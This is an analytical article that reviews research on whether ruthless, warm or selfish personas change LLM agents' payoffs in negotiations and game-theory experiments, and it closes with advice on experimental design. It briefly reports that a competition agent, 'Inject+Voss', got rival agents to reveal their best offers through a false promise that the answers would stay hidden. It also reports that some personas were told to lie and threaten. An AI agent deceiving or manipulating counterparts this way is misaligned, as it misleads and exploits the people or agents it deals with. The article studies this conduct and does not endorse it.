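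In the other two games, trading resources and haggling over a price, the cunning persona did raise the average payoff, but it changed the offers as well as the tone. In one haggling game, GPT-4 mocked the seller's asking price and opened with a bid of 10 for an object worth 60 to the buyer. Bianchi and colleagues found that both sides tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers. If the seller asks 60, a bid of 10 puts the halfway point at 35, while a bid of 40 puts it at 50. The low bid might therefore have worked just as well without the mockery.

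Pretending to be desperate also raised payoffs, by as much as 20% against the standard GPT-4, so a model didn't have to sound dominant to do better than the default. These results are mainly of historical interest now, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

### A competition with 180,000 negotiations

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a much larger test, a competition that the negotiation researchers Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan led from MIT. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, which then held over 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o mini, so they differed only in their prompts. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract, and each agent met every other agent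 in both roles.

The organisers had GPT-4.5 score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic toward the other side, and dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious offer. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5 was 0.76 for dominance and 0.78 for warmth, where 1 would be perfect.

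The organisers then estimated how an agent's gains changed with its scores. The table shows the estimated difference in gains between two prompts with the same dominance when one is 50 points warmer.

| Negotiation | Difference across all negotiations | Difference in completed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

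The sign flips in every row, as it does with the two sellers, although the $1 loss on the chair could easily be chance. Warmer agents tended to get slightly less from each deal but closed enough extra deals to come out ahead. In the contract negotiations, an impasse was worth only 500 points, while a typical completed deal was worth well over 2,000.

Dominance helped agents claim more value in negotiations that ended in a deal. A prompt 50 points more dominant was associated with about $4 more from a chair sale and 28 more points from a job contract. When impasses are included, only the chair result remains clearly positive, at about $3.

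Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to reach an impasse. But the dominance score alone had no clear relationship with reaching a deal in any of the four negotiations. Agents lost deals when their prompts lacked warmth. A ruthless agent in the everyday sense is both dominant and cold, and the coldness seems to be what loses deals.

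The entry "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to lie, threaten and attack, and it scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. In one negotiation it was selling a chair that it could otherwise sell to a shop for $40. The buyer could get a similar chair from the shop for $120, so the surplus was $80. The buyer offered $125, which would have given the agent a gain of $85, more than the entire surplus. The agent called the offer too low and insisted on at least $140, so the buyer went to the shop instead.

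"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. It was prompted to build rapport above all else and to use what it learned to extract "every drop of value". When selling the same chair, it said it would love to hear the buyer's plans for the chair. It lowered its price slowly from $150 and closed at $126 with a free cushion. The buyer thanked it, although the price was $6 more than the shop would have charged.

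The organisers chose these single negotiations as illustrations, but MIT Sloan reports the same pattern over the whole competition. Other agents routinely walked away from The Art of the Deal, and it had trouble claiming value. Therapist 2.0 reached deals and also claimed a lot of value, which shows that an agent can sound warm and still bargain hard.

The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", relied on a trick. It asked the other side to list its offers, including its best and final one, and promised that the answers would not be visible. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then pressed for terms close to the ones they had revealed. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition. This conduct was ruthless, but coding the agent's messages for threats and boasts would have detected little of it.

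The link between warmth and payoff has several possible explanations. Entrants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, limits and planned concessions before every negotiation, which could help any agent, warm or not. Every agent in the competition also bargained against GPT-4o mini, which may respond to courtesy more than newer models do. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in gains between individual negotiations, so neither reliably predicts how a particular negotiation will end.

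The entrants seem to have expected ruthlessness to help. After seeing their results in the preliminary round, they made their prompts more dominant and less warm on average.

### Aggressive instructions in Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), models bargained over things that people actually owned, unlike the imaginary chair and contracts above. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel for a week, without human intervention.

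Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One all-Opus market was real, meaning people exchanged the goods afterward. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

Some participants asked their agent to be friendly, and others asked it to bargain hard. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for aggression. Items that sold went for about $6 more if the seller had asked for aggression. But those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained nearly all of the difference.

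The table shows what was left. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if aggression had no effect. The last column gives the approximate range of effects compatible with each estimate and its p-value.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of aggressive instructions | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | 5.2 percentage points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
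| Sale price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price an aggressive buyer pays | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero, and if anything, aggressive buyers paid slightly more. But the intervals are wide, so this is weak evidence that aggression has no effect. Only a little over a third of items sold, so a gain of 5.2 points would be substantial, at about one extra sale for every seven.

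Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences matter because the median item sold for $12. For buyers, though, the estimated effect of aggressive instructions is too imprecise to support Anthropic's conclusion, since it is compatible with a saving of more than $3.

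The two comparisons also differ in quality. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and the same item often sold through Opus in one market and Haiku in another. A broken folding bike fetched $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, from the same buyer. Aggression was the participants' own choice and stayed the same in all four markets, so no item ever had both an aggressive seller and a mild one. (Randomly assigning the persona would fix this.)

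It is also unclear whether to adjust for the asking price. Aggressive participants may have owned better things, in which case the adjustment is right. If they asked for more because they were bargaining hard, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Either way, the person set the asking price before the agent wrote anything, so a higher price is poor evidence that an aggressive agent negotiates better.

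Anthropic doubts that the agents were ignoring their instructions. One employee asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and Claude played the part throughout, wiping away tears while it bargained for a folding bike. This shows that an agent can keep up a voice, but we would need to look at the offers to know whether agents with aggressive instructions opened lower and conceded less. If their offers were no harder than those of other agents, the experiment tested aggressive language more than aggressive bargaining.

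Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform. Both results could be right, because a prompt can help an agent in many ways besides making it aggressive.

### Knowing what the other side wants

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compared more than 30 models in over 5,000 negotiation games, and stronger models also did better there at the expense of weaker ones. Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. One might expect strong bargainers to do better by understanding what the other side wants, and ruthless personas often boast of finding an opponent's weak points.

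Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether understanding the other side's priorities leads to better results. Two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had randomly drawn priorities that the other couldn't see. In some conditions, the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of what mattered to the other side. Each condition had 100 negotiations. A score of 0 meant a result no better than walking away, and 1 meant the best possible contract.

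The published averages appear to cover only completed deals. Multiplying them by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal gives the last two columns.

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer, per deal | Seller, per deal | No deal | Buyer, per negotiation | Seller, per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
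| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Sellers did worse when they knew what the buyer wanted. Their score fell by 0.044 per completed deal, and by about a fifth per negotiation, which also counts impasses. Buyers gained from facing an informed seller in completed deals, but that gain disappeared when impasses were included. The two sides' combined score rose slightly per deal, from 1.10 to 1.12, but fell from 0.95 to 0.87 per negotiation.

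The rise in impasses from 13% to 22% could be chance. In a second experiment, only 5% of negotiations ended in impasse when neither side had the information, so these rates vary a lot from one batch of 100 negotiations to the next. But there is no sign that the information helped the sellers.

Cosentino and colleagues had a model extract each side's beliefs about the other from that side's written reasoning. Informed agents identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly, but they acted on them poorly. A seller who learns that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty should offer it in exchange for, say, a higher price.

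To check for such exchanges, Cosentino and colleagues compared each offer with the same side's previous one. They measured how far it moved toward what the agent thought the other side wanted, and whether it also moved toward the agent's own top priorities. When agents conceded, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities and often lost ground. This was worst for sellers when only the seller had the information, and for buyers when only the buyer had it. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or the interior, buyers got the option they wanted in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or interior got nearly the same price as sellers who didn't.

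Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. The proposals looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, impasses rose from 13% to 20%, which again could be chance. Sellers' average score per completed deal rose slightly, from 0.440 to 0.463, but their average across all negotiations, including impasses, fell from about 0.38 to 0.37.

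Final prices depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much price mattered to either side. A persona that boasts of knowing exactly what its opponent needs may therefore be right and still gain nothing from it. If a ruthless persona raises a model's payoff, an extreme opening offer is a likely reason. An experimenter could test this by giving every persona the same opening offer.

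### When toughness pays

Whether a hard bargainer earns more also depends on how many others bargain hard. Researchers can study this with a meta-game, in which each player's only move is to choose an agent to negotiate for them. The researchers have every pair of agents negotiate many times, put the average payoffs in a table, and look for an equilibrium.

In an invented example with a surplus of 100, two mild agents close 90% of their negotiations and split the surplus evenly. A tough agent closes 80% of its negotiations with a mild one and takes 70% of the surplus. Two tough agents close 10% of theirs and also split the surplus evenly.

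| Your agent | Payoff against a mild agent | Payoff against a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 45 | 24 |
| Tough | 56 | 5 |

A tough agent scores 11 points more than a mild one when everyone else sends a mild agent, but 19 points less when everyone else sends a tough one. Sending a tough agent is therefore the better choice only when fewer than about 37% of agents are tough. At that share the two choices score the same, and everyone averages about 37 points instead of the 45 they would get if all were mild.

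In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues estimated a meta-game from negotiations over how to divide items that each side valued differently. The players were nine language-model agents, built on models from 2025 or earlier, along with trained and scripted agents. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models, while OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit. This is some evidence that refusing to concede can improve an agent's payoff against some opponents, and an agent can refuse in perfectly courteous language.

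A bargainer whose offers are often refused can still do well. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and "Bayesian" agents, which update their probability estimates as they learn more. The Bayesian agents earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

A bargainer loses little from a rejected offer if they can make another. Suppose a seller doesn't know how much of a $100 surplus the buyer would give up, and every amount from $0 to $100 is equally likely. With only one offer, the seller should demand $50, which half of buyers accept, for an average gain of $25. With two offers, the seller should demand about $67 and then, if the buyer refuses, about $33. A third of buyers accept the first demand and another third accept the second, for an average gain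 of about $33.

Buyers refuse the first demand two-thirds of the time when the seller can make two offers, compared with half the time when the seller can make only one. Yet the seller with two offers closes more deals, 67% instead of 50%. The calculation assumes that buyers don't refuse the first demand just to get the second, and that they don't leave in anger, which insults could easily make them do.

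Curhan told Walsh that warmth may count for less when the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with coldness or disrespect to get a deal. A skilled hard bargainer should therefore press harder with this leverage. *LLM Rationalis?* tested four language models under different balances of power and measured how rigid their offers were. The models tended to take extreme positions regardless of their leverage, while people adjusted their positions to it. The same measurement would also show whether a ruthless persona makes a model concede less or only sound as if it will.

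The Art of the Deal lost its sale by demanding $140 from a buyer who could buy from the shop for $120. If the shop had charged $200, the buyer would have saved $60 by accepting, and might well have done so despite the insults.

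## Comparing personas under controlled conditions

The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0 ran on the same small model, but their prompts contained different negotiating advice as well as different personalities, so we can't tell from their results how much the advice and the personality each contributed. Attributing a difference in payoff to a persona requires running the same model through the same games twice and changing only the persona.

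### What has to stay the same

Both runs need the same version of the model and the same sampling settings. Running the two personas side by side is safest, in case the developer updates the model between runs.

The rules need to have the same wording and be in the same language for every persona. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o with a cooperative personality contributed much more often in a public goods game in English than in Vietnamese.

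Both personas should also face the same opponents, which is easiest if the opponents are scripted. They need the same information and advice as well. "You are a veteran who knows that amateurs fold too often" describes a character, but it also contains a useful fact about how opponents play. The conquistador prompt for Diplomacy had this problem because it came with instructions for capturing territory. One remedy is to give the neutral persona the same hint in plain language.

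Reasoning length is harder to deal with. A persona that makes speeches may leave the model less room for arithmetic, or it may lead the model to think for longer. An experimenter can give both personas the same reasoning budget and have the model write its message in character afterwards. But if a persona cuts the reasoning short and this loses money, the loss is a real effect of the persona, and a fixed budget would hide it. Running the comparison with and without the budget would show how much of the difference in payoff comes from reasoning length.

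### Two changes in one prompt

Most ruthless prompts change the stated objective along with the tone. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss et al., 2026), three models played games together, each with its own persona. The default prompt described a competitive game player who reads the instructions carefully. The malicious prompt added a goal ("win by any means necessary"), an instruction not to value cooperation or other people's well-being, and permission to lie.

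A model's goal alone can change its payoff. In the Stag Hunt, one of the games tested, two players get 4 points each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Over five rounds against someone who always hunts stag, a player who always hunts hare wins 15 to 0, while one who always hunts stag ties 20 to 20. A model whose goal is to finish ahead should therefore hunt hare, and one whose goal is to score the most points should hunt stag. If a malicious persona ends up with 15 points, the cause may be its goal rather than its tone.

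An experimenter can separate tone from objective by testing all four combinations. The payoffs below are invented.

| | No stated objective | "Maximize your payoff" |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral tone** | 50 | 58 |
| **Ruthless tone** | 48 | 55 |

An ordinary persona test compares only the top left cell with the bottom right one. The payoff would be 5 points higher with the ruthless prompt, and a reader might conclude that ruthlessness raises the payoff. The full table shows that the objective raised the payoff by 7 or 8 points and the ruthless tone lowered it by 2 or 3.

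Tone might also matter more once the model has an objective. A ruthless character with no goal may only posture, while one with the goal of earning points may make harder demands. To check, the experimenter subtracts the effect of tone in the left column from its effect in the right column. The difference here is −3 − (−2) = −1, so tone and objective act almost independently.

The left column is hard to keep free of objectives. Game rules often include a line such as "your goal is to maximize your total points", which the experimenter would have to delete. Even then, a model may assume that points are worth having, in which case the two columns will look alike. The bottom row has a similar problem, because words such as "crush" and "shark" suggest a wish to beat the opponent. Restricting the ruthless instruction to a way of speaking, such as "talk like a merciless tycoon", should reduce this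 problem. A third column with the objective "finish ahead of your opponent" would show whether the persona plays more like a model given that goal.

### Malicious and selfish players

Published experiments with malicious or selfish personas tend to report moves or attitudes more fully than payoffs. Chang and colleagues ran more than 3,500 games with four open models, but they focused on the default player, which answered a long questionnaire before and after each game. When all three players had the default prompt, the share of Machiavellian answers from Llama 3.3 70B rose by 6 percentage points, which could be chance. When one of the other two players was malicious and the other benevolent, it rose by 36 points. The answers of gpt-oss-120b hardly changed.

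This is another reason to use scripts, since a ruthless persona may make other models harsher.

Chang and colleagues come closest to comparing earnings in a test of two kinds of reminder. In one version, they repeated the default player's prompt before each of its turns. In the other, they also added statements that matched answers the model had given before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness. The default player won more often with the added statements in three of the four models. The test measured win rate rather than payoff, but the result doesn't support the idea that a gentler prompt makes a player lose.

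In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models twenty life stories, including that of a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain. Each character talked with GPT-4.1 mini and then chose to split or steal, for 15 rounds, with the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Self-interested and analytical characters exploited the other player most often, but the other player also exploited them slightly more often.

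Those two effects don't cancel out. A player who exploits the opponent in one round and is exploited in another gets 5 + 0 = 5 points, while two rounds of splitting bring 6. To come out ahead, a selfish persona has to exploit the opponent considerably more often than the opponent exploits it. Leon and colleagues don't give average payoffs, so it is unclear whether any persona managed this.

The data are also thin, with only 160 sessions, one for each combination of persona, model and temperature setting. Two of the models split in most sessions whatever life story they were given. The opponent was another model with no set policy, which Leon and colleagues acknowledge makes it a poor baseline. The personality groups don't always match what a reader would expect. For example, a character who "trains to win" ended up in the "principled" group, one of the most cooperative.

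Selfish prompts had a much stronger effect in the public goods game of Huynh and colleagues, in which three players could each contribute 10 points a round. With selfish personalities, GPT-4o never contributed, Mistral Large contributed about 1% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time.

The rules make it possible to work out what this was worth. If the pot is multiplied by 2.9, three contributors each gain 2.9 × 30 / 3 − 10 = 19 points a round, and three players who refuse each gain nothing. Someone who refuses while the other two contribute gains 19.3. The selfish policy therefore earns a third of a point more than contributing when the others are generous, and a group that adopts it gives up 19 points each. With a multiplier of 1.1, the group gives up only 1 point each and a lone refuser gains an extra 6.3. (Refusing every time is the equilibrium in both versions,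 because the players know the game lasts ten rounds.)

Some models may not play a ruthless role at all. *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mizuki Sakai and colleagues measured the five main personality traits of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. They then used prompts to push one trait to its highest or lowest value while holding the other four at the measured level. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect on cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. No setting produced clearly exploitative play, which Sakai and colleagues think may be due to safety training. If a ruthless persona earns no more than a neutral one, it may not have played more aggressively, as with the aggressive agents in Project Deal.

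### Fifty personas at war

Licato and colleagues compared personas by their results in PERIL, a board game they built that is similar to Risk. Players place armies on a map, attack neighbouring regions and try to conquer every region.

The researchers began with 175,000 short descriptions from a large collection of synthetic characters. GPT-4o mini rated each on five features: strategic thinking, military experience, likely skill at PERIL, risk-taking, and whether the description was about actions or character. A program then picked 50 personas that differed as much as possible on all five, which makes it easier to see whether any feature correlates with winning.

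The models set priorities before the game, each with a weight from 0 to 100, and a program used these to choose each move. One priority was to attack when the player has at least twice as many units as the defender, and another was to stop attacking. The program scored every legal move by the weights and picked one at random, favouring moves with high scores.

Licato and colleagues turned personas into weighted priorities in two ways. In the direct method, the model was given the list of priorities and set the weights in character. In the questionnaire method, it responded in character to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Each response raised the weights of some priorities and lowered others, using a scheme hidden from the model. GPT-4 drafted the questionnaire, and the researchers edited it.

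The 50 players then met in random pairs for 49 rounds of 25 games, or 1,225 games per run. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess, ranked the players. Each method had two runs. The table shows how strongly the features correlated with the final ratings when GPT-4o played the personas.

| Feature of the persona | Questionnaire, two runs | Direct choice, two runs |
|---|---|---|
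| Strategic thinking | 0.49, 0.40 | 0.08, 0.05 |
| Military experience | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.12, 0.03 |
| Likely skill at PERIL | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.14, 0.07 | 0.09, 0.02 |

Strategic personas did better, but only when the questionnaire translated their character into tactics. Results from three other models were similar but less consistent. Across all four models, the correlation between strategic thinking and rating was statistically significant in 9 of 14 runs with the questionnaire and 1 of 14 with direct choice.

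Risk-taking, the feature closest to ruthlessness, did not reliably correlate with success. The exception was one set of questionnaire answers from Mistral Small, which gave correlations of 0.45 and 0.34. Another set from the same model gave 0.18 and 0.15.

The final rankings were unstable, with a correlation of only 0.278 between GPT-4o's two questionnaire runs. Each player played only 49 games per run, so an average player's win rate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The direct players played the same number of games, but their rankings had a higher correlation, 0.524. This is probably because they differed more in strength, for reasons that had little to do with the five features.

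Noise in the rankings also limits how large the other correlations can be. If two runs correlate at only 0.278, no feature should correlate with the results at much more than √0.278, or about 0.53. The correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 for strategic thinking are close to this limit, so strategic thinking may explain most of the repeatable differences in the rankings. However, the 0.278 is itself uncertain because there were only 50 players.

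The results for individual personas should be treated with some caution. In one run, a geopolitical strategist came first and a giggling young child came last, as expected. But a persona with a fear of throwing things away came fifth, though that trait has no obvious connection to playing games well.

PERIL doesn't show that adding a persona improves play, because every player had one and there was no neutral baseline. Players from the two methods also never played each other. Some of the strategy came from the questionnaire, since people had decided which answers should lead to which tactics. A ruthless character description probably has to be translated into specific moves before it can affect the score.

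### Steering without changing the prompt

Two persona prompts always differ in length, vocabulary and hints. Steering a model's internal activity avoids this, because the prompt can stay identical.

Sun and Zhang gave Qwen 2.5-7B a set of 50 moral dilemmas, each paired with five instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish. They averaged the model's internal activity separately over the altruistic and selfish answers, and used the difference between the two averages as their altruism pattern.

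Steering changed both what the model said and how it played. In the Dictator Game, strong steering toward altruism increased how often the model used the word "kind" from 0.02 to 1.1 times per answer. It also raised the average gift from $15 to $55, which reduced the model's own payoff from $85 to $45. Steering away from altruism barely raised the payoff.

Steering can even change a model's words and its choices in opposite ways. Sun and Zhang built a second pattern for forgiveness and tested it in a game where the model decides how much money to entrust to someone who has betrayed it before. Strong steering toward forgiveness made the model write warmly about rebuilding confidence, which earned high forgiveness ratings. But it sent only around $30, and its choices were less forgiving than without steering.

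They also found that a model's own generosity and the generosity it expects from others are partly separate inside the model. A model with a ruthless persona could therefore defect because it is less generous or because it predicts that its opponent will defect. Asking the model to predict the opponent's next move in a separate call would help distinguish these two causes.

Strong steering can also make answers less coherent, so some changes in play may come from general disruption. An experimenter could test for this by steering just as strongly in a random direction. Outside the Dictator Game, most of the payoffs depend on how a second player responds, but Sun and Zhang recorded only the model's own choices. Their results therefore show changes in a small model's speech and moves, but provide little evidence about its earnings.

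### The same persona in bullet points

The layout of the prompt may still affect the results of an experiment that avoids all these problems. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote one persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. It described a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. Two copies of a model with the same persona then played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 times for each format.

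GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph, but in only 23.0% when it was written as a bulleted list. The average payoff fell from nearly 3 points a round with the paragraph to about 1.5 with the list. The table shows the change from the paragraph version for all four models.

| Model | Bullets: cooperation, in percentage points | Bullets: payoff per round | Table: cooperation, in percentage points | Table: payoff per round |
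|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.48 | −1.2 | −0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −1.49 | −14.3 | −0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −0.78 | −36.0 | −0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −0.01 | −7.7 | −0.14 |

The wording differed slightly. The bulleted list has a separate line telling the player to stay strategic and competitive, which might encourage defection. But the table has the same line, and GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated when given the table.

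Other changes mattered less. Describing the moves as "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points and its payoff by 0.42 points a round, but made no clear difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Showing the game's history as a story instead of a table lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points, but no change in the history's format clearly affected the other models.

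A rise of 19.3 points means GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard description, but those tests also used the paragraph persona, which had produced 98.2% before. Either something else in the prompts differed, or the same setup gave quite different results on different occasions. In either case, experimenters should run a new baseline alongside every new persona instead of reusing an old one.

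The best format also depends on the opponent. An earlier audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-5.2 play against scripted opponents. Against a script that always cooperates, the table version of the persona earned 2.00 points a round more than the paragraph version and 1.46 more than the bulleted one. Two points is the largest possible gap, reached only when one version always defects and the other always cooperates, so the table persona must have defected in essentially every round, including the first.

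Yet two copies of the table persona cooperated with each other about 97% of the time. Round one has no history, so the model must have been responding to some other difference between the two setups. One possible cause is the label for the other player, which was "opponent" in games against scripts and "other agent" in at least some of the games between models.

These audits show that a difference of a point or more per round between a ruthless prompt and a neutral one could come from formatting. The persona in the audits isn't ruthless, so they don't rule out an effect from ruthless personas. Ye and colleagues recommend testing several variants of a prompt rather than two, and testing several families of models before making claims about language models in general.

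### Deals, seats, wordings and sample size

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to give both personas the same deals. Suppose a neutral persona wins 40 chips with a good hand and loses 30 with a bad one, while a ruthless persona wins 45 and loses 25 with the same hands. The results swing by 70 chips, but the difference between the personas is 5 both times. Bargaining tests can do the same with the reserve prices of buyer and seller. (Luck adjustment in poker serves the same purpose.)

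Each persona should also play both seats equally often, because many games favour one, as Kuhn poker favours the second player.

The number of games needed depends on how much payoffs vary. Suppose their standard deviation is 30 points, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. A standard shortcut gives the number of games for each persona:

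n = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × (30 / 5)² = 576

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of games needed. With 30 games per persona, the smallest difference the test could detect with the same reliability is about 22 points.

Having both personas play the same deals reduces these numbers. If their results on each deal have a correlation of r, the experimenter needs about 576 × (1 − r) pairs, or about 230 when r is 0.6.

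As in the Werewolf test, the unit has to be a whole game, so Leon and colleagues' 2,400 rounds count as only 160 results.

The four-cell design estimates the average effect of tone by comparing both ruthless cells with both neutral ones, so 288 games per cell are enough to detect a 5-point effect. Testing whether the effect of tone depends on the objective takes four times as many games, because detecting a 5-point difference between the effects of tone under the two objectives requires 1,152 games per cell.

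Playing more games doesn't reduce the error that comes from testing only one wording of a persona. Suppose the true average payoffs of different wordings have a standard deviation of 5 points, and payoffs from individual games of the same wording have a standard deviation of 30. With 576 games of a single wording, the standard error for the persona in general is √(5² + 30²/576), or about 5.2 points, nearly all of it due to the wording. Splitting the same 576 games across eight wordings, with 72 games each, reduces the standard error to √(5²/8 + 30²/576), or about 2.2 points. The wordings should include different formats, and each ruthless version should have a neutral counterpart in the same format.

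When an experiment compares 50 personas, the one with the best score will usually have been partly lucky, so its score will tend to fall in new games. The weak agreement between PERIL runs suggests this kind of luck. The experimenter should pick the winner in one set of games and measure its advantage in another.

### What each design can show

The table is for designs that compare a ruthless persona with a neutral one in the same model, with enough games and several wordings. "Sounder play" means playing well against opponents beyond those in the test.

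| Design | Changed speech | Changed moves | Higher payoff against a given panel | Sounder play in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts or ratings of transcripts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Single choices, as in the persona vector tests | Yes | Yes | Only if the choice alone fixes the payoff | No |
| Copies of the same persona playing one another | Yes | Yes | No, because the opponents change with the persona | No |
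| Tournament among many personas, as in PERIL | Only if the players write messages | Yes | Only against that field | No |
| Full games against scripts, with paired deals and swapped seats | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four cells of tone and objective against the same scripts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate effects for tone and objective | No |
| Rewriting of finished messages | The experimenter sets it | Only the opponent's | Yes, for the wording alone | No |
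| Exploitability under each prompt | No | Yes | No | Yes, for the worst case in two-player zero-sum games |
| Full games against several new panels, in several games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, and more so the more varied the opponents |
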